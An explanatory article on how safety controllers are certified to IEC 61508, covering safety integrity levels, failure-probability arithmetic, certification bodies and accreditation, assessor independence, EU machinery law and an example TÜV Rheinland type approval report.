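# Functional safety certification: who certifies safety controllers and what the certificates attest

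## Safety controllers and safety integrity levels

In functional safety certification, an independent organisation assesses a piece of safety equipment, such as a controller, sensor or valve, against a technical standard and issues a certificate if the equipment conforms. The standard is usually IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. The best-known certification bodies include three German companies, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD and TÜV NORD, and the American firm exida. Their customers are mostly equipment manufacturers, who sell the equipment to refineries, chemical plants, power stations and factories.

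Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on an automatic protection system acting correctly when needed. A device that senses rising pressure and shuts a valve is one such system. A blast wall also makes a plant safer, but it is not part of functional safety because it protects passively.

### One safety function

A safety controller might, for example, protect a vessel that receives gas from a high-pressure pipeline. The plant's ordinary control system holds the vessel at 20 bar by opening and closing a control valve on the inlet. If that valve sticks open, the pressure climbs until the vessel bursts. To prevent this, the plant's engineers add a separate set of equipment. A pressure sensor on the vessel sends its reading to a safety PLC (a programmable logic controller built for protection duties), which compares the reading with a limit, such as 25 bar. Above the limit, the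 safety PLC cuts the current to a small solenoid valve, which releases the compressed air holding a large shut-off valve open. A spring then slams the shut-off valve closed.

The whole chain, from sensor through controller to valve, is one safety function. The safe state is the condition it brings about, with the inlet closed and the pressure no longer rising. The designers arranged the chain so that a power cut, a broken wire or a loss of compressed air also closes the valve. Many processes have a similarly convenient safe state, usually "off", but a pump that cools a hot reactor has to keep running, so a loss of power is itself dangerous.

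The separation from the ordinary control system matters because a fault in that system often causes the emergency. Friend (2017) describes the arrangement as an addition to the basic control system, monitoring the process independently and taking the plant to a safe state when control is lost.

An ordinary PLC could run the same program. It is an industrial computer that reads its inputs, works through its logic and sets its outputs many times a second. But it can fail dangerously without anyone noticing. If the transistor that feeds the solenoid valve fails as a short circuit, current flows whatever the program commands. The shut-off valve stays open, as it does in normal operation, so nobody notices the fault until the pressure rises and the valve does not close.

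A safety PLC has extra hardware and software to guard against this kind of hidden fault. Typically, two or three processors run the same program and compare results, while self-tests check the memory, the processor and the clock. The controller also tests its outputs by switching them off for a few thousandths of a second, too briefly for the valve to react. If a transistor is stuck on, a second switch in series can still cut the current. If the controller finds a fault it cannot tolerate, it switches its outputs to the safe state. These protections cost more money, and a fault in the protection system may sometimes shut down a healthy plant.

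### Random and systematic failures

Engineers divide failures of a safety function into two classes. A random hardware failure comes from the physical breakdown of a part, such as a capacitor drying out, a spring cracking or a solder joint opening. Nobody can predict when a particular spring will crack, but across thousands of similar springs in similar service, the proportion that crack each year is fairly steady. Engineers can therefore give the part a failure rate, in failures per hour.

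A systematic failure comes from an error that somebody made in specification, design, software, installation or maintenance. For example, a technician may enter a pressure limit of 250 bar instead of 25, or a programmer may overlook what happens when a counter reaches its maximum. The error is present from the day it is made, rather than developing with age, and it produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. A design error is also present in every copy of the product, so neither replacing the unit with a new copy nor installing two identical units side by side removes it.

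How often systematic failures occur therefore depends on how many errors remain and how often the plant creates the conditions that trigger them. Nobody knows either in advance. Once someone finds an error, they correct it, and the past record no longer applies. This is why only random hardware failures are assigned a failure rate.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of the third edition of IEC 61508, states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The draft instead sets requirements for avoiding and controlling errors, based on industrial experience and judgement. A manufacturer or plant designer who has met all the requirements may then treat the numerical target for the safety function as achieved. This convention may well be sensible, but it is not based on a measurement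 of systematic failures.

Products carry a separate grade called systematic capability (SC), which runs from 1 to 4 and rates how well the product's development guards against errors. This grade limits the safety integrity level at which a designer may use the product. For example, a designer would not normally use an SC 2 controller in a function that has to reach level 3, however rarely the controller's components fail.

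### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade of required risk reduction, derived from the hazard. If the control valve on the vessel sticks open about once in ten years, and the plant's owner will accept a burst vessel no more than once in 2,000 years, the safety function has to prevent all but one in 200 of the bursts that would otherwise occur. It may therefore fail at most 0.5 per cent of the times it is needed.

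That fraction is the average probability of failure on demand, PFDavg. IEC 61508 divides it into four bands, each ten times stricter than the one before. Under the standard, the bands below apply to functions that are needed no more than once a year.

| Level | PFDavg | Factor by which the function reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
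| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The vessel needs a factor of 200, so its safety function has to reach SIL 2. The standard has a parallel table of dangerous failures per hour for functions that act often or continuously, such as the interlock on a machine guard that workers open many times a day.

The IEC draft does not allow a target below 0.00001, the bottom of the scale, for a single safety system of this rarely used kind. According to the draft, this limit is what relatively complex systems, including programmable ones, can currently achieve, and simpler designs might do better.

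### Calculating the probability of failure

For a single chain without duplication, a short formula gives a good estimate from two inputs. The first is the dangerous undetected failure rate, λDU, which is how often, per hour, a device fails in a way that disables the protection and that its own diagnostics miss. Failures that the diagnostics catch matter much less, because the system can go to the safe state or the staff can repair the device within hours. The second input is the proof-test interval, T, the time between the periodic tests in which technicians check that the device still works, for example by making the valve close.

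Immediately after a successful test, the probability that a hidden failure is present is zero. It then grows in a nearly straight line, and just before the next test it has reached λDU × T. An emergency may come at any moment in between, so the figure that counts is the average, which is half the final value:

PFDavg ≈ (λDU × T) / 2

If the shut-off valve has a dangerous undetected failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure every 228 years, and technicians test it once a year (every 8,760 hours), its PFDavg is (5 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760) / 2, or about 0.0022. With rates of 1 × 10⁻⁷ for the sensor and 1 × 10⁻⁸ for the safety PLC, the same formula gives about 0.0004 and 0.00004. Failure of any one of the three disables the function, so their probabilities add up to about 0.0027. This total is within the SIL 2 range and meets the vessel's target of 0.005.

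These rates are illustrative, but the proportions are plausible. The valve contributes about four fifths of the total and the controller less than 2 per cent. The 61508 Association's *The IEC61508 Project Manager's & Project Engineer's hymn sheet* (2017), a leaflet from a British industry group that promotes sound use of the standard, ranks the parts in the same order. It describes the PLC as usually the most reliable part of the chain, even without a certificate, the sensor as less reliable but robust, and the valve as unreliable. It adds that almost everybody buys a certified PLC, while only some buyers ask for a certificate with the valve.

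The test interval matters as much as the hardware. If the plant's management extends it from one year to four, the total rises to about 0.011, and the same three devices provide only SIL 1. The formula also assumes that each test finds every hidden failure and that technicians then repair them all. This is optimistic for a valve that they can only partly stroke while the plant is running.

Redundancy is the usual remedy when one device is not reliable enough. With two shut-off valves in series, either one can stop the gas, so protection is lost only if both fail. The probability that both fail is higher than the product of their individual failure probabilities, because a single cause, such as dirty gas or a careless technician, can disable both.

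To claim a SIL, the designer must achieve a low enough PFDavg, stay within the limit set by systematic capability, and meet a minimum redundancy requirement. The most common form of that requirement depends on the device's safe failure fraction, the share of its failures that are safe or detected.

A SIL applies to a complete safety function, not to a single device, because the devices' failure probabilities add up. Three devices that each contribute 0.0005, which is in the SIL 3 band, total 0.0015, which is in the SIL 2 band. The 61508 Association says that a collection of "SIL 3" parts often achieves only SIL 1 or SIL 2 once connected. The phrase "SIL 3 controller", common in sales literature, can properly mean only that the controller is suitable for a SIL 3 function if the other parts are good enough too.

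### The family of standards

IEC 61508 has seven parts. Part 1 contains the general requirements, Part 2 those for hardware and Part 3 those for software; the rest supply definitions, examples and guidance. The standard is generic rather than specific to one industry. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, traces its roots to the process industries but says it was always intended as a basis for other sectors to adapt. Committees have adapted it for several industries, and three of the resulting or related standards often come up alongside it.

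IEC 61511 covers refineries, chemical works and similar plants in the process industry. A company that develops a new safety PLC follows IEC 61508, while the engineers who choose that PLC, connect it to a sensor and a valve, and maintain the resulting system follow IEC 61511. According to IEC (2026), the main part of the current series dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017.

Two overlapping standards cover machinery. IEC 62061 keeps the SIL scale, up to SIL 3, and uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour, since most safety functions on machines act often. It originally covered electrical control systems but now extends to other technologies; IEC (2026) published the current consolidated version in March 2026. ISO 13849, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers hydraulic, pneumatic and mechanical controls as well as electrical ones. It grades them by performance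 level, from "a" to "e", instead of by SIL. The two scales measure much the same thing, and level "e" corresponds to SIL 3. The certificate for a factory safety PLC often names both standards.

The second edition of IEC 61508, which IEC (2010) issued to replace the 1998 edition, is still in force at the start of December 2026. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, an entry in an online catalogue of standards, shows the 2010 text as the published one and records that voting on the third edition of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026. The catalogue gives the same date for the hardware part. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The changes in Part 1 include more detailed requirements on the competence of people, new requirements on the independence of those who check the work, and a clarification of how the standard applies to artificial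 intelligence.

### An assessment, a manual and no certificate

IEC 61508 requires an independent functional safety assessment and a safety manual, which states the conditions under which a product's safety claims hold. It does not require certification. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) points out that the standard has no requirements for certificates at all, including any that they be complete or correct. A product without a safety manual does not comply with the standard, even if it has a certificate.

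Certifiers agree that certification is optional, even though they sell certificates. Intertek, a large testing and certification company, says so in *What IEC 61508 Certificates Really Mean* (2026). IEC does not certify anything itself. The foreword to the IEC draft leaves certification to independent bodies and disclaims responsibility for their services.

The independent assessor does not have to be an outside company either. The required degree of independence rises with the SIL, from a separate person to a separate department to a separate organisation, and a large manufacturer may be able to use its own safety organisation if it is sufficiently detached. According to exida, the standard requires evidence that assessors are competent but does not require them to be formally accredited. Most buyers of certified equipment, exida says, nevertheless insist on a certificate from a technically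 competent, accredited body.

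## The certification bodies and who accredits them

Plant owners and engineering contractors ask for certificates because they seldom have the time or expertise to check every device against IEC 61508 themselves. The consultancy Risknowlogy, in *IEC 61511 Does NOT Require SIL-Certified Devices*, calls this a practical shortcut and a business decision. The shortcut's reliability depends on who checked the device.

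### From boiler inspection to safety controllers

The TÜV companies began as associations of boiler owners. Steam boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century. After one wrecked a brewery in Mannheim in 1865, owners in the region founded an association whose engineers inspected its members' boilers. Similar associations followed across Germany, and the German states came to accept their inspections in place of inspections by state officials. The associations later took on lifts, electrical installations and motor vehicles. In the 1930s they adopted the name Technischer Überwachungsverein (TÜV), or technical inspection association.

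TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD and TÜV NORD are separate companies that share the TÜV name and compete with one another. exida stresses that they are privately held, not government-owned. Associations descended from the old inspection clubs still own much of their stock. Mergers have reduced the number of TÜV companies, and exida counts only these three as still active in functional safety. That count omits SGS-TÜV Saar, which grew out of a joint venture between the Swiss testing group SGS and a smaller TÜV company and also certifies safety products.

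Functional safety certification dates from the late 1980s, when manufacturers were starting to offer programmable controllers to replace hard-wired relays. An inspector can follow a relay circuit on a drawing, but a program needs a different kind of examination. Engineers at the TÜVs followed VDE 0801, a German standard for computers in safety-related systems, and graded controllers by requirement class, from AK 1 to AK 8. Classes 5 and 6 correspond roughly to today's SIL 3.

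IEC 61508 replaced this national scheme with an international one in 1998, which made it easier for firms outside Germany to compete. William Goble, an American reliability engineer, and Rainer Faller, a former TÜV manager, founded exida in 1999. Several of its assessors also came from the TÜVs. According to exida, certification bodies outside Germany have carried out most functional safety certifications since the standard appeared.

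Other certification bodies include London-based Intertek, CSA Group of Canada, UL Solutions of the United States and BSI, which is also Britain's national standards body. All four are general testing and certification businesses, and functional safety is a small part of their work.

The boldest claim about market share comes from exida, which states in *Certification* that it has done more functional safety certifications than all other major certification bodies combined. Elsewhere it claims only to have completed more IEC 61508 certifications in the process industries than any other organisation, and puts its total at over 600 products by June 2017. It also quotes a 2015 study in which the market research firm ARC Advisory Group named it the clear leader in certifying safety devices. The claim about the process industries is easier to believe, because exida has concentrated on sensors,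 valves and controllers for process plants, whereas the TÜVs also do much work on factory machinery and cars. An outsider cannot easily test either claim, because each certifier publishes its own list and decides whether a family of twenty similar valves counts as one product or twenty.

### What accreditation adds

The word "certificate" has no legal protection, and the 61508 Association notes that any party can issue one, in any form, with or without testing. A certificate may cover only a few clauses of a standard if the manufacturer and the issuer agree.

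Certification bodies usually distinguish themselves through accreditation. A national accreditation body examines the certifier and formally recognises it as competent and impartial for a stated range of work. Germany's accreditation body is DAkkS, Britain's is UKAS and Ireland's is INAB. EU law allows each member state only one such body, which may not operate for profit. The United States has several, and ANAB is among the largest. A certifier can hold accreditation from more than one country. For example, exida holds it from both ANAB and INAB.

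Accreditation always refers to a particular standard for the certifier's own work, and three of these are relevant here:

- ISO/IEC 17065 applies to organisations that certify products. Among other things, it requires that whoever takes the final decision on a certificate has had no part in the evaluation.
- ISO/IEC 17025 applies to laboratories that test and calibrate. It deals with matters such as the condition of instruments and the uncertainty of measurements.
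- ISO/IEC 17020 applies to inspection bodies, which examine an individual item or installation, such as a plant's finished shutdown system, and report whether it conforms at that time.

ISO/IEC 17065 is the accreditation standard that matters most for an IEC 61508 product certificate. A laboratory accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 can reliably measure how a controller behaves at 70 °C, but this skill does not help it judge whether the programmers worked from a sound specification. exida likewise describes assessing functional safety as a very different technical field from measuring currents, voltages and temperatures.

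The scope of an accreditation is usually public. DAkkS's *Annex to the Partial Accreditation Certificate D-ZE-11190-01-02* (2024) gives the scope for TÜV SÜD Rail, a Munich subsidiary of TÜV SÜD that, despite its name, also certifies industrial controls. The seven-page annex names one certification scheme, TÜV SÜD Rail's own procedure of January 2021, and then lists standards with their publication dates. The list starts with the 2010 texts of Parts 1, 2 and 3 of IEC 61508, followed by standards for machine controls, electric drives, industrial robots, light curtains, household appliances and the process industry. DAkkS has put gas detectors and industrial data networks under household appliances, so the headings are only a rough guide.

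A TÜV SÜD Rail certificate to a standard missing from that list would fall outside this accreditation. The annex sets no upper limit on the SIL and lists no products or assessors. It gives the scope only as of its date of issue, 11 January 2024, and DAkkS keeps the current scope in an online directory.

An accredited company can also issue certificates that its accreditation does not cover. According to exida, some certification bodies do not follow their accredited process and so are not allowed to print the accreditation body's logo on the certificate. The company's website proves little, so a buyer has to look for the logo on the certificate itself and compare the standard listed there with the published scope. Intertek (2026) advises buyers to ask which scheme the certifier's accreditation covers and, if the certifier has no accreditation, to check for themselves that the assessment followed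 IEC 61508.

Accreditation is also limited because the accreditation body does not repeat the assessment of each product. Its staff visit the certifier from time to time, read its procedures, interview its assessors and review a selection of project files. exida's published totals rose from over 500 in June 2016 to over 600 a year later, which suggests roughly 100 certifications a year. If an accreditation body reviewed ten files a year at a certifier of that size, it would have about a one in ten chance of opening the file with a mistake confined to one product, and the reviewer would still have to notice the mistake.

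Sampling is better at catching habitual failures. If a certifier routinely skips the software review, or gives complex projects to unqualified staff, almost any ten files will show it. Accreditation is therefore fairly good evidence about how an organisation works and weaker evidence about any one certificate. The 61508 Association similarly says that many certificates from bodies without accreditation are good, that some from accredited bodies are not, and that accreditation simply means more checks. It also suggests that the individual assessor's competence may matter more than the organisation's. It recommends asking a certifier, among other things, how often the accreditation body audits it and how many functional safety assessments it performs each year.

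### Recognition across borders

Accreditation bodies evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for their own work, and agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. These agreements help exporters because they give American buyers, for example, a reason to accept a German accreditation. Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the agreements for testing, calibration and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran those for certification.

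A single organisation with a single agreement replaced both on 1 January 2026. The new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), is a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand. It announced that existing accreditations would stay recognised and that certifiers could keep using the old marks during the transition. Regional groups, such as the one for Europe, still organise the mutual evaluations. For someone reading a functional safety certificate, mostly the names and logos change.

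UKAS sums up mutual recognition of accreditation as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". This recognition gives a buyer reason to think that each certifier runs its own scheme competently, but there is no common certification scheme for IEC 61508. The 61508 Association says that no globally recognised approach exists, and the scheme in TÜV SÜD Rail's accreditation scope is the company's own. Two certifiers can therefore hold accreditation recognised in each other's countries and still differ in what evidence they ask for and how often they return to the manufacturer.

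### How independent the assessor must be

Separately from accreditation, clause 8 of IEC 61508-1 sets out who may carry out the functional safety assessment that the standard requires. The text of the first edition (IEC, 1997) gives assessors access to everyone involved in the development and to all relevant information and equipment. They then recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

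An assessment must take place before the hazard is present, which for a chemical plant means before start-up. According to Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), the standard calls for several assessments that go deeper as the design matures, and they should not be treated as a single audit at the end of the project. In the process industry, IEC 61511 divides them into five stages. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* says a plant cannot omit the third, which takes place just before start-up.

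The standard recognises three degrees of independence: an independent person, department or organisation. Sammarco and Fries (2003) briefly define the first two in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, a set of recommendations for American mine operators and their suppliers. An independent person has no part in the activities under assessment and no direct responsibility for them, so a colleague from another project could qualify. An independent department is separate from every department responsible for those activities. An independent organisation also has separate management and resources, but it can still belong to the same company, as the previous section explained.

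Which degree applies depends on the SIL:

| Assessor | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Sufficient | Sufficient for familiar designs | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Independent department | Beyond the minimum | Minimum for novel or complex designs | Sufficient for familiar designs | Insufficient |
| Independent organisation | Beyond the minimum | Beyond the minimum | Minimum for novel or complex designs | Minimum |

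The grid comes from the 1997 text, and Yokogawa gives the same levels for the 2010 edition. At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the developers must choose between two degrees of independence and justify the choice. The stricter one is more appropriate if they have not built anything similar, if the design or its technology is new or complex, or if its features are not standardised. The most demanding safety function sets the required independence for the whole system, so a controller with twenty SIL 1 functions and one SIL 3 function needs an assessor with the independence required for SIL 3.

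This grid applies to building the safety system itself. IEC has a parallel grid for the work around it, such as analysing the hazards, installing the equipment and operating it, based on what would happen if the system failed. Its four categories are minor injury, serious permanent injury or one death, several deaths, and very many deaths. Analysing a hazard that could kill several people, for example, requires at least an independent department. According to Genorma, the third edition will have an annex on levels of independence that covers functional safety assurance activities more generally.

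Most safety PLCs are for functions up to SIL 3. A manufacturer updating a familiar SIL 3 controller could satisfy clause 8 by using its own separate department, provided it can justify the choice. If it hires a TÜV or exida instead, it is often buying more independence than the standard requires, for its customers' sake. Smaller firms may have to hire an outside assessor, because a firm with thirty engineers in one department can hardly form a second, separate one. Intertek, which sells such assessments, reports that many companies discover this problem only after their intended assessors have joined the design team.

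Product certification and the functional safety assessment under clause 8 are not necessarily the same service. The 61508 Association says it is not unusual for a certifier to believe it has provided simple certification while the manufacturer believes it has received a formal functional safety assessment. The manufacturer may then hold a certificate but lack the assessment that the standard requires. The association recommends that the two parties define the service in their contract. A later section covers whether a certifier can remain impartial towards a customer who pays it.

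### Notified bodies and EU machinery law

Certification to IEC 61508 is voluntary, but EU law requires an outside assessment for certain machinery products. Before selling a machine or a machine safety component in the EU, the manufacturer must show that the product meets the law's essential health and safety requirements, declare this in writing and attach the CE mark. For most machines the manufacturer carries out this assessment alone, but for some listed products it must involve a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the task.

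Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 will replace the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, on 20 January 2027. Its new list of products, Annex I, has two parts. According to the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), a paper from Northern Ireland, where EU machinery law still applies, products in Part A always need a third-party assessment. Part A includes safety components that rely on self-evolving machine learning. Manufacturers of products in Part B may assess them themselves if they have followed a harmonised standard that covers the relevant requirements. Products outside Annex I don't need a third-party assessment.

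A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has formally cited for a particular law. A product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Logic units for safety functions, a legal term that includes safety PLCs for machines, are in Part B, so their makers can avoid using a notified body if they follow a suitable harmonised standard in full.

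Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) points out that IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, so it does not offer this option. IEC 62061, the machinery standard derived from it, was harmonised under the old Directive. A manufacturer may still rely on IEC 61508 but, according to IEC guidance reproduced in Omron's *Is Application Of IEC 61508 Compulsory Under Any EC Directive?*, must explain in the product's technical file how the standard supports each legal requirement.

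The same company often acts as both a notified body and an IEC 61508 certifier. For example, exida is a notified body under the Machinery Directive and also certifies products to IEC 61508, although it states that IEC 61508 certification does not require notified body status. An EU type-examination certificate from a notified body is part of a legal procedure for selling a product, while an IEC 61508 certificate meets a customer's request. If a certifier's brochure calls it a notified body, a government has designated it under some piece of EU law, but that law may be unrelated to the safety PLC on offer.

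The changeover date has moved once. A correction to the Regulation changed it from 14 to 20 January 2027, as IBF Solutions' comparison of the two texts shows. In January 2026, industry associations asked for a further delay to the cybersecurity provisions only. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) proposed December 2027, to match another EU law on the security of digital products.

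A late amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the amendment brings the EU's requirements for high-risk AI in machines into machinery law, through further legislation due by 2 August 2028. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* confirms that the general starting date did not change.

According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Directive governs machinery placed on the market up to and including 19 January 2027. Manufacturers cannot choose between the Directive and the Regulation at any point. EU law applies the cutoff to each unit rather than each model, so two identical controllers that leave the same factory a few days apart may fall under different laws.

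## How a product is assessed, certified and kept under review

Certification of a safety controller often begins during development, because an assessor who first sees the product when it is ready for sale can do little except accept or reject it. TÜV Rheinland's *Functional Safety Product Assessments* describes three phases: a concept inspection while the manufacturer is still specifying the product, a main inspection with tests, and certification. The company calls this procedure type approval because its inspectors examine samples and documents that represent a design, not every unit produced. Other certifiers divide the work differently but assess much the same things.

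### Application and concept review

The manufacturer applies for certification of a named product and states its intended use, the standards it should meet and the SIL it should be suitable for. The certifier replies with a quotation. Under TÜV Rheinland's *Testing and Certification Regulations (TCR)*, the quotation does not guarantee the result, and the manufacturer pays for any extra work caused by late, wrong or incomplete documents. Intertek's *Functional Safety Certification Program & Mark Guidance*, which concentrates on machinery, adds a certification plan that fixes the standards and methods before the evaluation starts.

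If a manufacturer orders an examination of only some components or aspects of a product, TÜV Rheinland makes no statement about the product as a whole.

A manufacturer new to the standard can begin with a gap assessment. BSI compares the firm's documented procedures with the standard and lists the omissions to resolve before the formal assessment (BSI, 2017). BSI also sells this service separately to firms unsure whether to proceed. A firm that discovers at this point that it lacks usable development records may well give up or restart the design.

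For the concept review, the manufacturer submits the safety requirements, the planned architecture and an explanation of how the product will detect its own faults. The assessor looks for weaknesses that would be hard to fix later. For example, a safety PLC might have two processors that compare results but take their timing from the same clock. If the clock slows, both processors slow and their results still agree, so the controller reacts too late without detecting the fault. Adding a separate time check is easy while the circuit exists only on paper, but it can take months once the manufacturer has laid out the boards and written the software.

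Intertek issues an "attestation of conformity" for a design or a first build, and reserves its type certificate and mark for products that have reached the pre-production or production stage.

Assessors who are involved early risk helping to design a product and later judging their own ideas. TÜV Rheinland lists a product's deficiencies in its test reports but does not propose solutions. exida bars anyone who has worked on a project as a consultant from assessing it.

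### Examining the development process and the design

The audit of the manufacturer's safety management addresses systematic failures. The manufacturer supplies its procedures, project plans, review records and test plans. The assessor then visits, interviews the engineers and follows individual requirements through the records. For example, if the controller must react within 100 milliseconds, the records should contain a design document that divides up this time, another engineer's review of that document, and a test that measures the reaction time.

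A manufacturer can easily run a missing test late, but a missing review is harder to remedy because it should have shaped the design earlier, and nobody can honestly write minutes for a meeting that didn't take place. The manufacturer may have to repeat part of the development.

For the hardware analysis, the manufacturer submits circuit diagrams, board layouts, parts lists and usually an FMEDA, a table showing how each part of the device can fail, how often, and whether the device's diagnostics detect the failure. The next section explains the arithmetic. The assessor checks the sources of the failure rates and traces the effects of selected failures through the circuit. If the diagnostics miss too many dangerous failures, the manufacturer must add diagnostics or redundancy, or accept a lower SIL.

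The software review starts from the specifications, the source code with the programmers' comments, the test results and a list of the programming tools. The 61508 Association (2023) has published templates for this review because assessors and developers both need a clearer understanding of what the standard demands of software. A template from the 61508 Association (2023) on configuration management, the control of versions and changes, deals with matters such as these:

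- whether the manufacturer restricts access to the code and documents
- whether every change leads back to a change request, with a reason and an approval
- whether the manufacturer formally documents each release
- whether someone checks, when loading the software into the product, that it is intact and completely replaces the earlier version

Poor version control can stop a project even if the code is faultless. If the manufacturer cannot show which source files produced the firmware in the test sample, nobody knows which program the tests covered. A later section addresses the harder question of how much an assessor can learn about the program itself.

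### Tests, safety manual and decision

In a fault-insertion test, engineers deliberately damage or disturb the product. They may connect a signal line to ground, disconnect a component or corrupt a memory cell with a debugging tool. The controller has to detect the fault within the time the manufacturer claims, then either go to the safe state or carry on safely with its remaining channels. The results are a check on the FMEDA. If a shorted transistor is listed in the table as a fault that a self-test catches, but the controller does not react to it, the manufacturer must correct the design or the table.

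For the environmental tests, a laboratory exposes samples from the manufacturer to heat, cold, humidity, vibration and electrical interference. A safety device may shut down under severe interference, but it must not lose its protective function unnoticed.

The certifier does not have to run all these tests itself. TÜV Rheinland accepts results from an accredited laboratory after a plausibility check. If the laboratory is not accredited, as is common for a manufacturer's own laboratory, a TÜV expert has to watch the tests and assess the equipment and set-up.

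The assessor also compares the draft safety manual with the analysis behind it. If the calculations assume a proof test every year and repairs within eight hours, the manual has to state both assumptions. An omission like this is easy to correct, but the product does not comply with IEC 61508 until the manufacturer corrects it.

The assessors then write their report. The manufacturer gets a reasonable period to correct any deviations and pays for any further inspections. The file then goes to people who took no part in the evaluation, as ISO/IEC 17065 requires. Intertek splits this stage into a technical review of the results and a final decision, which confirms that all the earlier steps took place. TÜV Rheinland lets outside experts test and inspect but allows only its own employees to decide on a certificate. Reviewers who work from a file are well placed to notice a missing test or a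 contradiction between two documents, but they are much less likely to notice a fault that the assessors overlooked.

### exida's safety case and TÜV type approval

exida organises its assessments around what it calls a safety case. exida lists every requirement of its certification scheme and records, for each one, an argument that the product meets it and the evidence for that argument. It bases this method on a passage in IEC 61508 that makes conformity depend on demonstrating that the product meets each clause. In the view of exida, a certificate and a report that only assert general compliance do not satisfy that passage.

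*Open IEC 61508 Certification of Products* describes the same method and argues that anyone should be able to review the full safety case, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. It also argues that the certifier should publish a report on the assessment and the product's limitations.

Medoff and Yozallinas (2018), in *IEC 61508 Functional Safety Assessment*, give a public summary of one such case. It concerns the DeltaV SIS, a safety PLC from Fisher-Rosemount Systems, part of the American automation company Emerson. exida had already certified the product to the 2000 edition of IEC 61508, so the assessors concentrated on what the 2010 edition had added and on a representative subset of the changes to the product. They went through 26 requirements for modifications, of which these are three:

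| Requirement | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Verify each change again | Engineers inspected the changes, tested them and ran an automatic code analysis | Review minutes, test reports, analysis results |
| For SIL 3, revalidate the entire system | The plan for the changes provided for full revalidation | Analysis of the changes' impact, validation results |
| Name the staff for the change and specify the competence they need | Nobody had specified the competence, but experienced developers from the original team did the work | Issue-tracking system |

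The manufacturer had met only half of the last requirement. The assessors accepted the developers' experience in place of the other half, which is reasonable for modest changes by an established team. They also recorded this concession where readers can find it, whereas a report that gave only an overall result would have left it out.

A TÜV type approval report usually covers subjects such as hardware and software in turn and gives a result for each. TÜV Rheinland also has written instructions and checklists for the individual steps of an evaluation, so its method may differ less from exida's than it appears to. exida claims that few other certifiers prepare a safety case, but it competes with them. It publishes a summary report with each certificate, which helps buyers, but the full safety case normally contains the manufacturer's confidential information. According to exida's *Certification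 Scheme List*, the document that defines its scheme is available on request.

In some other fields, such as railways and offshore oil, a safety case is an argument that a particular system is acceptably safe despite its hazards. exida's version is an argument that a product meets a list of requirements. This works well for making sure that no requirement is forgotten, but less well for catching dangers that nobody thought to put on the list.

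### The Tricon 10.2.1 report

Manufacturers seldom publish full type approval reports, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has put one on its website. The document, TÜV Rheinland's *Zertifikat Nr./No. 968/EZ 105.06/06* (2006), consists of a certificate and a 13-page test report on version 10.2.1 of the Tricon, a safety PLC from Invensys's Triconex business. The Tricon has three parallel channels and acts on the result that at least two of them agree on.

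TÜV Rheinland made its offer on 8 November 2005. Two inspectors worked on the project from January to October 2006, and the company issued the certificate on 31 October. The project took almost a year, although it covered only two new plug-in modules and changes to a system that TÜV Rheinland had already approved. One of the new modules reads up to 64 sensor signals, and the other switches up to 32 outputs.

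For the rest of the system, the inspectors relied on earlier work, citing three type approval reports, from 2001, 2005 and 2006, and four reports on environmental tests. A reader who wants to know how TÜV Rheinland assessed the original Tricon would have to find the older reports.

The two companies divided the work on the new modules as follows:

| Subject | Triconex | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
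| Development process | Supplied plans and procedures | Audited the process in Irvine on 24–26 January and 11–15 September |
| Documents | Supplied specifications, manuals and software sources | Reviewed the documents with Triconex for completeness and consistency |
| Failure analysis | Analysed representative failures and inserted faults where the analysis was inconclusive | Checked the results and took part in witness tests |
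| Probability of failure | Built the models and spreadsheets | Checked them |
| Software | Wrote and tested it | Reviewed the design and the test results, and witnessed testing |
| Electrical safety | Wrote an evaluation | Checked the evaluation and the circuit-board layouts; practical tests followed |
| Environment and electrical interference | Supplied the modules | TÜV Rheinland tested them |

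The last test, which shows whether the modules withstand their surroundings, is therefore the clearest case of independent testing. The inspectors relied largely on Triconex's analyses and tests to judge whether the modules detect their own faults and whether the firmware works. This is normal, since IEC 61508 makes the developer responsible for verifying its own product, but it means the value of the approval depends on how thoroughly the inspectors checked that work.

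The report gives few details for judging this. The inspectors spent eight days in Irvine, and every failure they checked, real or assumed, was either detected or led to the safe state. The inspectors do not record how many faults Triconex inserted, how many of those tests they watched or how much source code they read. The perfect result means little unless we know how hard the faults were to detect. The inspectors did find contradictions in the documents, which Triconex then corrected, so their review was more than a formality.

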